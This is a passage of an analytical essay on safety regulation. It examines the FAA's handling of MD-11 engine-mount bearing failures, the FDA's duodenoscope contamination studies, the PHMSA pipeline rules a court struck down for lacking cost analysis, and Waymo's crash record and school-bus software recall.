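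With a replacement limit, the regulator depends less on inspectors finding a hidden crack. The limit is about two thirds of 6,058 cycles, the lowest count in Konopka's list, which leaves some margin. But that count is the age of an aircraft with the old bearing design, so it is only a rough guide to how long the new part will last.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. LEX 18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* reports that the investigation was still open at the first anniversary of the crash in November 2026. In July, Funk reported that the final report might come late in 2026 or early in 2027.

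### What a regulator could have concluded

Before the crash, the FAA did not recognize the earlier failures as the series of warnings they now appear to be, partly because it had not received reports of most of them. The NTSB found ten earlier failures, of which airlines had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA. They had reported only two to both and one to neither. According to AVweb's account of the hearing, witnesses explained that even the FAA's own records were hard to search because airlines used inconsistent names and codes for the same part.

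The FAA also had many other problems to consider. It receives about 4,000 safety reports a year from Boeing and classifies around half as potential safety issues, and only 50 to 100 lead to directives. In 2008 it had a report of a broken bearing and an assurance from the manufacturer that the lugs would hold. FAA adviser Melanie Violette testified that the lug crack never entered the formal review process, and that the decision might have been very different if it had. It would be unfair to expect the FAA to have grounded the MD-11 on the information it had then.

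Boeing had more evidence. By February 2009 it knew of five bearing failures, three of which had involved damage to a lug. No engine had come off, but five cases offered little reassurance. Even if each failure had a 45% chance of eventually causing the loss of an engine, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no losses in five independent cases. The evidence was weaker still because mechanics had found those bearings before the damage could progress fully.

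The claim that a broken bearing was safe therefore depended almost entirely on the structural analysis, and damaged lugs were a good reason to recheck that analysis. Former crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had already described failures of the bearing race as a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin. Boeing, which had inherited responsibility for that company's aircraft, later reached the opposite conclusion.

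With Boeing's information, a regulator could reasonably have ordered a single inspection of every MD-11's bearings and asked airlines to report the results. This would have cost much less than grounding the fleet and would have shown whether the known cases were isolated. After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 other MD-11s and found bearing failures on three (Lee, 2026, *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs*). That is 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 30%. Inspectors might have found fewer in 2009, when the fleet was younger, but the later result shows that a count of reported failures can badly understate how common a hidden fault is.

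Part 39 would still have required the FAA to find that the condition was unsafe. With the fan blades, this finding was easy to make after the first failure, because debris had escaped from an engine in flight. With the bearings, the finding depended on whether a lug could fail, which Boeing denied on the basis of its analysis. A request for more information would have been easier to justify than a permanent test schedule.

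The strongest criticism of the FAA concerns the extension it approved after Boeing's 2014 request. Because the request was to relax an existing inspection, the FAA could have refused it without proving that the lugs were unsafe. At the hearing, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy complained that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures". An FAA witness said the agency relied on the applicant for the supporting data, according to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*.

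In the FAA's defence, the inspection concerned the lugs, and engineers did not then classify the bearing as a principal structural element (a part whose failure could be catastrophic). But one lug had already cracked by 6,058 cycles, less than a third of the original limit. The FAA could have found this out by asking Boeing for every report of damage to the parts whose inspection would be delayed. Keeping the old limit might not have prevented the crash, since nobody knows whether the damage was visible when the aircraft reached 19,900 cycles, but it would at least have required a close inspection of the lugs before the aircraft's last 1,143 flights.

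## Medical endoscopes that stayed contaminated after cleaning

The FAA extended the inspection schedule for the MD-11's engine mounts without knowing how many of their bearings had broken. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked similar data on duodenoscopes, the instruments doctors use to reach the bile ducts. In 2015 it ordered the manufacturers to find out how often these scopes still carried dangerous bacteria after hospitals had cleaned them.

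### A lever that is hard to clean

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube with a light and a camera. A doctor threads it through the mouth and stomach into the top of the small intestine to diagnose and treat problems in the pancreas and bile ducts. American doctors perform more than 500,000 of these procedures, known as ERCP, each year. After each procedure, hospital staff clean and disinfect the scope and use it on another patient.

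The bile duct opens in the side wall of the intestine, so the doctor uses a small lever at the tip of the scope, called the elevator, to bend instruments towards it. Ordinary gastroscopes and colonoscopes have no elevator. Fluid and tissue can lodge in the recess around the elevator, and staff must raise and lower it while they brush and flush both sides. Older models also had a cap permanently glued around the tip, which protected patients from metal edges but made the crevices harder to reach.

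Some duodenoscopes had another weakness, a seal that could leak and let bacteria grow where no brush could reach. Olympus and Fujifilm, two of the three companies selling duodenoscopes in the US, had switched to a "closed-channel" design, which uses this seal to close off the channel for the elevator's control wire. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that neither company submitted the change to the FDA for clearance. Newmarker's *Dangerous Scopes Needlessly Injured Hundreds* reports that a 2012 Dutch investigation of a contaminated Olympus TJF-Q180V, a closed-channel model, found a worn sealing ring and heavy brown scale.

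### Infections that nobody traced to the scope

In autumn 2013 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) alerted the FDA to a possible link between duodenoscopes and bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. The FDA's *Infections Associated with Reprocessed Duodenoscopes* reports that patients were infected even where staff had followed the manufacturer's cleaning instructions. The FDA did not warn hospitals until February 19, 2015, after a newspaper article about an outbreak at a Los Angeles hospital that infected seven patients, three of whom died. By then, scopes had infected at least 195 patients across the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals failed to report outbreaks linked to tainted scopes, Senate report says* (2016).

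Senate staff later linked closed-channel duodenoscopes to at least 25 incidents and 250 infected patients worldwide between 2012 and spring 2015. The FDA had identified only 142 infections since 2010, according to HeraldNet's *More infections from dirty scopes in U.S. hospitals* (2016). Even the Senate count may have been too low, because the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (2016) cited an FDA document that pointed to more cases.

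An infection from a contaminated scope could go unrecorded for several reasons. A contaminated scope looks and works like a clean one, so a doctor had to suspect it after the patient became ill. Infections follow 2–4% of ERCP procedures, and most come from the patient's own bacteria, so doctors usually had another plausible explanation. *A narrative review on current duodenoscope reprocessing techniques and novel developments* points out that hospitals mainly notice these outbreaks when an unusual resistant bacterium appears in several patients. If a scope passed on an ordinary strain, the hospital would probably treat the patient without ever linking the infection to the scope.

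Hospitals that did make the connection often failed to report it properly. Senate staff found that none of the 16 or more American hospitals with outbreaks appeared to have correctly filed the required federal report. Olympus also failed to file adequate reports on infections in Europe in 2012 and 2013. It later pleaded guilty to three counts of distributing misbranded devices. The court fined it $80 million and ordered it to forfeit another $5 million.

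Doctors often cited a 1993 paper that put the risk of infection at one in 1.8 million endoscopies. That estimate pooled duodenoscopes with simpler scopes. A later analysis of device reports found 146 duodenoscope infections from 1997 to 2015. Most were reported from 2010 onwards, when doctors performed about three million ERCP procedures. Even these incomplete reports imply a rate of nearly one in 20,000, about 90 times the 1993 estimate.

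### What section 522 allows

The FDA used section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Postmarket surveillance*. It lets the agency order a manufacturer to study a device already on the market. The device must be in class II or III, the moderate- and high-risk classes, and meet at least one of four conditions:

- its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health;
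- the FDA expects significant use in children;
- it is meant to stay in the body for more than a year;
- it supports or sustains life outside a hospital or similar facility.

The first condition, which the FDA used for duodenoscopes, concerns the consequences of a device's failure, not its frequency, so a manufacturer can't defeat an order merely by showing that failures are rare. The section also doesn't require the FDA to show that the benefits exceed the cost, as the NRC usually must for a backfit, or that an unsafe condition already exists, as the FAA must for an airworthiness directive.

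An order begins with a "surveillance question" that the FDA wants answered. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan, the FDA has 60 days to review it, and the study must start within 15 months of the order. Under eCFR's *Postmarket Surveillance*, a manufacturer that objects can propose a less burdensome way to answer the question, or seek an exemption for a particular model by showing that the question does not apply to it. A manufacturer that stops selling the device must still finish the study unless the FDA excuses it.

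A manufacturer that fails to comply commits a prohibited act, and its device is legally misbranded. The government can seize the device, seek an injunction or civil penalties, or prosecute.

The main limit on the FDA's power under Section 522 is time. The agency can require up to 36 months of surveillance. Except for some devices used in children, a longer period requires the manufacturer's agreement or a dispute process. Section 522 is therefore a good way to measure a fault but a poor basis for a permanent test schedule. It also applies to manufacturers rather than hospitals, which made the duodenoscope studies much harder to carry out.

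### More than three years for a first result

On October 5, 2015, the FDA ordered Olympus, Fujifilm and Pentax to determine whether staff could follow the cleaning instructions, what percentage of scopes remained contaminated after cleaning, and why. To answer the second and third questions, the companies had to sample scopes that hospitals had used and cleaned, and culture the samples for bacteria.

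The studies should have started by early January 2017, but more than a year later the companies had collected only 37 of the 3,412 planned samples. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2018) to Olympus states that the company had not recruited a single hospital. The agency sent similar letters to Pentax and Fujifilm on the same day, March 9, 2018, and gave all three companies until the end of the year to process every sample.

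| Manufacturer | Samples required | Collected by early 2018 | Final results for high-concern bacteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympus | 1,736 | 0 | TJF-Q180V: 35 of 859 (4.1%); TJF-160F/VF: 56 of 850 (6.6%) |
| Pentax | 850 | 20 | ED-3490TK: 48 of 794 (6.0%) |
| Fujifilm | 826 | 17 | ED-530XT: withdrawn before the study finished |

The companies were only partly to blame for the delay. The FDA approved their sampling plans only in November and December 2016, a few weeks before the legal deadline. Experts had also questioned whether the available culturing method was reliable, and the FDA, the CDC and the American Society for Microbiology did not publish a standard protocol until February 2018. Hospitals could refuse to take part, and had some reason to, since a positive result meant losing the scope. Of the 33 sites that Olympus eventually invited, 17 did not take part. Still, Pentax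 and Fujifilm had each recruited two sites while Olympus had none.

The FDA's strongest threat, to seize products, was probably not very credible. These three companies made all the duodenoscopes sold in the US, so a seizure would have left patients without ERCP, a procedure that can save lives. A fine was more realistic. The warning still seems to have worked, because Olympus began sampling in October 2018 and finished about a year later. The FDA published the first interim results in December 2018, more than three years after its order, and doctors had performed at least 1.5 million ERCPs in the meantime.

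### Ten times the expected contamination

Olympus's published study, *A prospective, multicenter, clinical study of duodenoscope contamination after reprocessing* (Okamoto, Sczaniecka and colleagues, 2022), describes the method most clearly. Trained staff flushed and brushed the scope's channel, swabbed the tip, and then flushed and brushed the elevator recess. A laboratory filtered the fluid and incubated it for 72 hours. A single colony of a "high-concern" organism (one often associated with disease, such as *E. coli*) counted as positive.

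The FDA had designed the studies assuming that fewer than 0.4% of scopes would be contaminated. At 0.4%, Olympus's 1,709 samples would have produced about seven positives, but they produced 91. Fifteen of the 16 sites had at least one positive sample, so the problem was not confined to a few careless hospitals.

Part of the difference came from a more sensitive test. The 0.4% figure came from a review of one programme that cultured only a tenth of each concentrated sample and so could miss contamination below about ten colonies. With that detection limit, Okamoto and colleagues would have counted only 18 positives, or 1.1%, so even heavy contamination was more than twice as common as expected.

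Some positives may also have come from the sampling itself. Reviewers found improper technique in 42 of the 101 sampling procedures they checked, and one of 59 scopes that had been sterilized and then put through a washing machine still tested positive. Gut bacteria are better evidence that something survived from an earlier patient. The laboratory isolated nine such organisms from the newer Olympus model and 40 from the older one, so at most 1.0% and 4.7% of the samples, respectively, contained them. The other positives may still have been harmful, because *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which thrives in water, is one of the most common causes of duodenoscope outbreaks.

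Careless cleaning does not explain the results either. Reviewers identified cleaning errors in only 26 of the 94 cases they examined. The companies' other studies suggested that staff often struggled to understand the instructions for the older scopes. The director of the FDA's device centre acknowledged in *Statement from Jeff Shuren, M.D., J.D* in December 2018 that following the instructions was "not sufficient to avoid all infections".

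The two Olympus models give regulators a good reason to test more than the design that first causes alarm. The TJF-Q180V was the model in the Dutch investigation and in Olympus's criminal case, but its predecessor, the TJF-160, had the higher contamination rate, so an order limited to the TJF-Q180V would have missed a serious problem. This does not prove that the original TJF-Q180V was safer, because the FDA had cleared a modified version in January 2016 and the older TJF-160 scopes may have been more worn.

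### How many patients did the scopes infect?

If 5% of scopes were contaminated with high-concern bacteria, about 25,000 American procedures a year would use a contaminated scope. In 2017 the FDA received fewer than 100 reports of infected patients, which is less than one for every 250 such procedures. Either most contaminated scopes don't harm patients or most of the harm isn't reported.

Okamoto and colleagues cite limited data from outbreaks, in which 12–41% of patients exposed to a contaminated scope developed infections. Applied to 25,000 procedures, those rates would give roughly 3,000 to 10,000 infections a year. The upper end is hard to believe, because if 2–4% of all ERCP patients get an infection, that is 10,000 to 20,000 people, most of them infected by their own bacteria. Outbreaks are also a biased sample, because people notice them when a bacterium spreads easily. And a scope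 with one colony is presumably less dangerous than one with thousands. But a few thousand infections from scopes could plausibly go unnoticed in the total.

The studies therefore showed that the fault was common, but not how much harm it did. The companies could fairly point this out, and Olympus reminded its customers that the FDA itself considered an individual patient's risk relatively low. The FDA also noted that infection reports had fallen by 62% between 2015 and 2017, and hoped that better cleaning was responsible. That may be right, but reports could also have fallen as publicity faded, and nobody had measured contamination in the same way before 2015. FDA (2019) then described 45 new reports of infected patients in less than six months, and three deaths in 2018.

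### Why not culture every scope?

A hospital could hold each scope until a culture came back clean, as Olympus's study did. Transporting the sample and incubating it for 72 hours could keep a scope out of use for about four days. To test after every use, a hospital performing five procedures a day would need about 20 scopes. With fewer, it would have to delay procedures for patients with blocked bile ducts, some of whom need treatment urgently. The FDA consistently told patients not to cancel or delay a procedure without consulting their doctor.

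Monthly testing is much more practical, taking up about 13% of each scope's time, but it only finds some kinds of contamination. If a scope is damaged, or bacteria have formed a protective film inside it, the problem will probably still be there at the next test. If someone missed a cleaning step, a culture taken a week later is unlikely to reveal it, and a clean result is little assurance that the scope will be clean for the next patient. The usual formula for a test interval assumes that a fault lasts until someone finds it, as a broken valve does, but contamination in a scope only sometimes lasts that long.

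*Is Post-Reprocessing Microbiological Surveillance of Duodenoscopes Effective in Reducing the Potential Risk* describes monthly testing at an Italian hospital unit with four duodenoscopes. In the first round, three were heavily contaminated, with up to 2,600 colonies of a single species. After three successive positive cultures, the hospital sent those scopes to the manufacturer and reviewed its cleaning. It found only one further problem during the three-year programme. Finding the contaminated scopes was clearly worthwhile, but the study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show how many infections the testing prevented.

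The FDA encouraged hospitals to culture their scopes but left the decision to them. That was reasonable in 2015, when its expert panel wanted more evidence that the method worked. By 2019, the agency had a standard protocol and results from more than a thousand samples, but it put more emphasis on changing the design.

### New designs, and new tests for them

In August 2019 the FDA recommended that hospitals start moving to duodenoscopes with disposable parts, or to fully disposable ones once they became available. A removable cap gives staff better access to the elevator, and a disposable elevator needs no cleaning. The agency conceded that some hospitals could not switch immediately because of cost and limited supply, Infection Control Today reported.

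Okamoto and colleagues objected that disposable scopes would be expensive, would create a lot of waste and might not work as well. They argued that the risk of a failed procedure could exceed the low risk of infection. Olympus had a commercial interest in reusable scopes, but the concern is legitimate, because a patient doesn't benefit from a scope that spreads no bacteria if it can't reach the bile duct. The concern applies less to reusable scopes with a disposable cap, which Olympus itself was selling.

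The FDA also required testing of the new designs, issuing further section 522 orders in 2019 to the makers of scopes with disposable caps. Fujifilm's ED-580XT had two positives in its first 417 samples, or 0.5%. The FDA's *Use Duodenoscopes with Innovative Designs to Enhance Safety* (2022) cited this result when it urged hospitals to complete the transition. The final rate was higher, at 1.1%, but still far below the 4–6% typical of older models. The comparison is imperfect because Fujifilm never finished the study of its own older scope.

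By April 2022 the manufacturers had stopped marketing scopes with fixed caps in the US, and Olympus was replacing the TJF-Q180V free of charge with the TJF-Q190V, which has a disposable cap. But in November 2023 Olympus (2023) wrote to doctors about infections and positive cultures involving the TJF-Q190V and two related models, and updated the cleaning manuals.

In May 2025 Olympus changed the instructions again. Surveillance data had suggested that contamination was higher when staff began manual cleaning more than an hour after the procedure and soaked the scope first, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Duodenovideoscope* (2025). Infection reports alone probably would not have revealed this, because few reach the FDA and a hospital may not connect an infection with the scope until long after the cleaning.

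Olympus issued another recall in October 2025, covering 7,023 TJF-Q190V scopes in the US, after continued reports of infections and positive cultures. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall EVIS EXERA III Duodenovideoscope* (2025) lists device design as the cause, although the agency can revise that finding while a recall remains open. The recall did not remove the scopes from hospitals. Instead, Olympus sent new training materials and recommended on-site training. Fujifilm's good result with a disposable cap on one scope could not establish that a different company's scope was clean.

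## Gas pipelines: requirements a court struck down for want of cost analysis

The FDA could order the duodenoscope studies without first showing that they were worth their cost, but the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates American oil and gas pipelines, has to show this for its safety standards. In August 2024 a federal appeals court struck down four of PHMSA's requirements because the agency had not done so. One of them set how soon a pipeline operator must re-examine a dent.

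### A duty to justify each standard

Under 49 U.S.C. 60102(b)(5), PHMSA may propose or issue a standard "only upon a reasoned determination" that its benefits justify its costs. Congress added this requirement in 1996. PHMSA must publish a risk assessment with its proposal, submit it to a committee of outside experts, and weigh costs and benefits again before issuing the final standard.

Unlike the NRC's backfit rule, the pipeline statute doesn't require a "substantial" gain in safety, so a cheap test with a modest benefit could pass. But PHMSA has no equivalent of the nuclear exception for adequate protection. The statute's purpose is "adequate protection against risks to life and property", yet PHMSA must consider cost in deciding how to provide it, unless another statute requires the standard. The duty to estimate costs and benefits is relaxed when PHMSA adopts an industry standard that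 draws no significant objection, so, as with nuclear engineering codes, a test that companies have already accepted is easier to impose.

In 2010 a gas pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, California, killing eight people, and it took 95 minutes to stop the gas. PHMSA later required many new and replaced pipelines to have valves that close automatically or by remote control. In its proposal, PHMSA analysed only transmission lines, which carry oil and gas over long distances, but the final rule also covered some gathering lines, which collect oil and gas from wells. In *GPA Midstream Association v. United States Department of Transportation*, Judge Ginsburg (2023) held that PHMSA had to justify the rule for gathering lines specifically.

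PHMSA had argued that the two kinds of line posed similar risks. Ginsburg replied that their costs could still differ, for example if fewer gathering lines already had motorized valves. PHMSA also said that operators could seek exemptions for sites where the valves weren't feasible. The court rejected this argument because it would shift the burden of proof to operators, when the agency had to show that the rule was suitable. The NRC had relied heavily on the same kind of answer when nuclear companies objected to its valve tests.

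The benefits were also in doubt. The study PHMSA relied on assumed that the pipeline would certainly break, and in the worst possible way. Ginsburg objected that a rational analysis must include the probability of a rupture, which the study described as low. For gas lines, the study found no net safety benefit in any scenario unless the valves closed within 10 minutes of the break, but PHMSA's rule allowed 30 minutes from the time the operator identified the rupture.

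### Seams that the old standard did not mention

The 2024 case concerned a rule on gas transmission lines that PHMSA issued in August 2022, 11 years after it first said it was considering changes. The Interstate Natural Gas Association of America (INGAA), which represents pipeline companies, supported the rule in general but challenged five of its standards.

One of the requirements concerned welded seams. Manufacturers make some pipe by bending a sheet of steel into a cylinder and welding the edges together with an electric current. They used low-frequency current before 1970 and have since used high-frequency current, which makes a better weld. Corrosion along the seam can split either kind of pipe open.

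An industry standard that PHMSA had already made binding required operators to repair corroded low-frequency seams immediately, but it didn't mention high-frequency seams. The 2022 rule required immediate repair of both types if the operator calculated that the pipe would fail at less than 1.25 times its maximum allowable operating pressure. The requirement applied only after an inspection had found corrosion, so it was a duty to repair rather than to test. PHMSA still had to justify its cost, as it would for a new test.

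Much as the NRC had claimed that its valve condition required no additional resources, PHMSA stated that the change would add no cost because operators already had to make these repairs. This was wrong for high-frequency seams. INGAA pointed out the mistake when it asked PHMSA to reconsider, but PHMSA refused to change the rule. In court, PHMSA argued that high-frequency seams had a high risk of failure. Judge Pan (2024), in *Interstate Natural Gas Association of America v. PHMSA*, answered that this risk concerned only the benefits, and that PHMSA could not weigh them against a cost it had failed to recognize.

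The court struck down the requirement only for high-frequency seams. This left a fairly narrow gap, because operators must still immediately repair metal loss on any gas transmission pipe if its predicted failure pressure is 1.1 times the maximum operating pressure or less, or if the corrosion is deeper than 80% of the wall thickness. The ruling therefore mattered mainly for high-frequency seams with a predicted failure pressure between 1.1 and 1.25 times the maximum operating pressure. PHMSA could have estimated how many such seams operators find each year and what each repair costs.

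### How soon to look at a dent again

Another of the challenged standards set something close to a test interval. Operators must repair certain dents immediately or within a year. The 2022 rule let them postpone the repair if an engineering analysis showed that the dent was not about to cause a failure. They then had to estimate the dent's fatigue life, meaning the time until repeated changes in pressure would make the pipe fail there, and divide it by a safety factor to find when they must reassess it:

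reassessment interval = fatigue life / safety factor

PHMSA chose a factor of at least five, while INGAA had proposed two. For a dent with a ten-year fatigue life, PHMSA's factor requires reassessment within two years, and INGAA's would have required it within five.

The factor allows for error in the estimated life. With a factor of two, the operator will reassess the dent before it fails as long as the estimate is less than twice the true life. With a factor of five, the estimate can be almost five times the true life. The right choice depends on how accurate the estimates are and how much it costs to reassess dents more often.

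PHMSA said almost nothing about accuracy and nothing about cost. It stated that a factor of five gave an adequate safety margin, and cited an industry publication that recommended a factor between two and five. Judge Pan found that this did little to explain why PHMSA had chosen the top of the range. The missing cost analysis was the more serious failing, and the court ruled against the standard on that ground.

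INGAA wanted the court to remove only the safety factor and keep the rest of the dent provision. PHMSA replied that without the factor, the whole provision had to be removed. An operator could still have postponed a repair, but the only deadline for reassessment would have been a general limit of seven or ten years, depending on location. The operator could then have left a dent with a ten-year fatigue life unexamined until the year it expected the dent to fail. The court doubted that PHMSA would have allowed postponement on those terms, so it struck down the entire exception.

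This would have made INGAA's victory expensive for its members, who would have had to repair dents they could otherwise have monitored. INGAA asked for a rehearing, and nobody opposed the request. On December 10, 2024, the court changed the remedy and sent the dent provision back to PHMSA without striking it down (PHMSA, *Pipeline Safety*, 2025). The exception and the safety factor of five therefore stayed in force.

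### Cracks, corrosive gas and excavations

The court also struck down a standard for repairing cracks. PHMSA had proposed requiring immediate repair if a crack's predicted failure pressure was no more than 1.1 times the maximum operating pressure. The final rule raised the threshold to 1.25, so operators would have had to repair more cracks immediately. PHMSA argued that 1.1 left too little margin, but it did not analyse the cost of the change.

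When the court struck down the new threshold, it left no pressure-based rule for immediate repair of cracks. On this point, the ruling left less protection than the industry had been willing to accept, since INGAA had maintained throughout that a threshold of 1.1 was sufficient. Operators still had to act immediately if a crack, together with any metal loss, went more than halfway through the wall or was too deep for the inspection tool to measure.

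The court struck down a requirement to monitor and limit internal corrosion because PHMSA contradicted itself about the cost. PHMSA said in one place that the requirement would add no costs, and in another that it might add costs that were hard to calculate. It did have figures showing nearly 150 corrosion-related incidents and $200 million in damage over 12 years. That is about $17 million a year, so a programme that cost more than that would need other benefits, such as saving lives, to be worthwhile, even if it prevented all the damage.

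The standard that survived was the closest of the five to a mandatory test. Corrosion and high stress can together crack a pipeline, which is called stress corrosion cracking (SCC), and one way to look for the cracks is to dig up parts of the pipeline and examine them directly. The rule required at least three excavations in each "covered pipeline segment", where the proposal had used the term "SCC segment". INGAA claimed that the new wording could triple the number of excavations. PHMSA said the two terms meant the same thing, and the court adopted that interpretation. INGAA could not argue that PHMSA should have analysed the cost of requiring a set number of excavations, because it had not raised that point when it asked the agency to reconsider. The standard's survival is therefore little evidence of whether three excavations are worth their cost.

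### What the court decided

Pan found that PHMSA had not done the analysis needed to conclude whether the benefits of the four rejected requirements justified their costs. She did not find that the costs of any of them exceeded the benefits. The ruling does not prevent PHMSA from adopting the same requirements again, including a safety factor of five for dents, with a proper analysis. The court did not rule on INGAA's other complaints about those four standards, such as its claim that PHMSA's preliminary analyses were inadequate.

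It is also unclear how finely PHMSA must divide its analysis. The agency argued that it could evaluate the combined effects of related provisions. The court didn't need to decide how far this was allowed, because PHMSA had not calculated the cost of the crack standard. If PHMSA may combine everything, it could justify testing both old and new seams even when the test is worthwhile only for old ones, because the benefits for old seams would cover the wasted cost of testing new ones. *GPA Midstream* requires a separate justification for gathering lines, but the court did not decide in either case whether pipes with different seams need separate justifications.

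### A seam test that still stands

An older rule, section 192.917(e)(4) of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires targeted testing of susceptible designs. It is part of PHMSA's integrity management programme, which requires operators to assess gas transmission lines at least every seven years in places where a rupture could do the most harm. According to PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026), the rule covers pipe with older kinds of seam, including low-frequency welds. Operators must give this pipe priority and use tools proven capable of finding seam defects.

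The choice of tool matters because an inspection can find ordinary corrosion and still miss a defect in the weld. PHMSA notes that engineers once thought no tool travelling inside a pipe could reliably detect corrosion that preferentially attacks a seam. They can now detect it by combining a magnetic tool with one that finds cracks. INGAA did not challenge this rule in the 2024 case, and it was still in force when PHMSA made its latest proposal in July 2026.

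PHMSA can also respond to an accident by ordering one company to act, without writing a rule for the whole industry. According to the Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, the agency investigated an accident on a Florida Gas pipeline and ordered the company to inspect and repair the line. The cost duty in section 60102(b)(5) applies to standards, so an order like this is probably a quicker way to get a suspect pipeline inspected, but it does not by itself cover similar pipe owned by other companies.

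### PHMSA's second attempt

In January 2025 PHMSA removed the requirements that the court had struck down. In May it asked for suggestions on improving its repair rules. INGAA, AGA and GPA (2025), three gas industry associations, noted in reply that pipelines' safety record had improved in recent years. An association of state pipeline regulators credited the integrity management rules with the falling accident rate and warned PHMSA not to weaken them. Either side can cite the improved record, because it is not possible to tell from the record alone which requirements produced it.

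The July 2026 proposal accepts most of what INGAA asked for. It would set the threshold for immediate repair of cracks at 1.1, and lower the threshold for corrosion along low-frequency and other older seams from 1.25 to 1.1. A crack would need immediate repair at a depth of 70% of the wall's thickness instead of 50%. Operators would have one year to deal with cracks between those depths in high-consequence areas and two years elsewhere. PHMSA does not propose to restore the special repair rule for high-frequency seams.

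The change from 1.25 to 1.1 is smaller than it looks, provided operators do the calculation properly. PHMSA says it chose 1.25 for cracks partly to allow for errors in the inspection tools. Under the proposal, operators would have to account for those errors separately. If a tool's error could make the predicted failure pressure 10% too high, an operator who subtracts that 10% would have to repair any crack with an initial ratio of about 1.22 or less. With a 5% error, the cut-off would be about 1.16. Companies would benefit from using better tools, but safety would depend more on whether they estimate the errors honestly.

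For seams, PHMSA also argues that targeted inspections make the extra margin unnecessary. This is only partly convincing. Inspections designed for seams are more likely to find defects, but they can be up to seven years apart, and a defect just above the threshold can grow in the meantime. The proposal deals with this by requiring operators to respond to less severe seam corrosion within one or two years.

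PHMSA now proposes a safety factor of two for dents in gas pipelines and five for dents in hazardous liquid pipelines, where pressure changes cause fatigue faster. It would also require a detailed computer analysis of every dent, because researchers found that simpler methods could overestimate a dent's life by well over 100%, enough to cancel a safety factor of two. Some operators wanted more freedom to use the simpler methods. The smaller factor is more defensible with the detailed analysis than without it.

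According to PHMSA, the data it reviewed showed no meaningful difference between a factor of two and a higher one for gas pipelines. Most dents last so long that the general limit determines when the next assessment is due anyway. Where that limit is seven years, the choice between a factor of two and a factor of five matters only for dents with an estimated life of less than 35 years. PHMSA cites one operator that analysed 31 dents in detail and found that 29 would last at least 25 years. For those 29, a factor of five would bring the next assessment forward by at most two years.

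This weakens the case for five, but also means keeping it would cost little. Operators save more from being allowed to postpone repairs at all. INGAA estimated that the exception would avoid about 572 unnecessary excavations a year and save a sample of its members $85.8 million, or $150,000 per excavation. An analysis that separated the value of the exception from the cost of the safety factor would have served PHMSA better in 2022, and would still be useful now.

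PHMSA expects the whole proposal to save the industry about $390 million a year. That total uses the top of its estimated range for gas pipelines, $214.6 million to $241.7 million. The Pipeline Safety Trust, an advocacy group, had urged the agency to keep the safety margins it adopted in 2022 and not to deregulate without considering the effects on safety and the environment. The comment period closed on September 8, 2026, and PHMSA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Until it does, gas operators who postpone a dent repair must still divide the dent's fatigue life by at least five.

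## Driverless cars: good average records and particular failures

Pipeline companies had an improving safety record, but nobody could tell which rules had produced it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has much stronger evidence because it can compare its cars with human drivers in the same cities, and its cars have a much better safety record. Even so, California barred them from its freeways in November 2026 because they kept driving into lanes closed for construction.

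### What 271 million miles show

Waymo has analysed 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars were in 0.67 crashes that injured someone per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, a reduction of 82%. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about three instead of 58.

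Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal regulator, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties. It adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this increase, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it has published the data, and the methods come from peer-reviewed papers.

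The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on freeways. It includes too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. It also combines all software releases, so a fault in one release may hardly affect the total. Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

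The analysis counts only crashes, so it leaves out incidents such as a car illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo acknowledges that the comparison is not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. It relies on an internal review of each software release to decide that.

### A fault that arrived with an update

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in a filing that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

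The software already had a feature to stop the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. This change introduced a fault that could make a car waiting for a school bus wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and set off again. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

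Waymo sent out a fix between November 5 and November 17 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. By then every affected car had the new software. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

These 12 citations show that an average crash rate can be a poor guide to performance in one scenario. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, or roughly 17 million miles between mid-September and mid-November. At the rates in Waymo's analysis, its cars would have had about 11 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 64 for human drivers. If all 12 cited cars had hit a child, the total would have been about 23, and Waymo could still have reported 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

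The Austin school district counted 19 violations that autumn. Its lawyer complained that five came after Waymo's November 5 letter assuring the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five cars may not have had the fix yet, since the rollout took until November 17. That delay cannot explain the violations in January, when the district's count reached 23 (Education Week, 2026).

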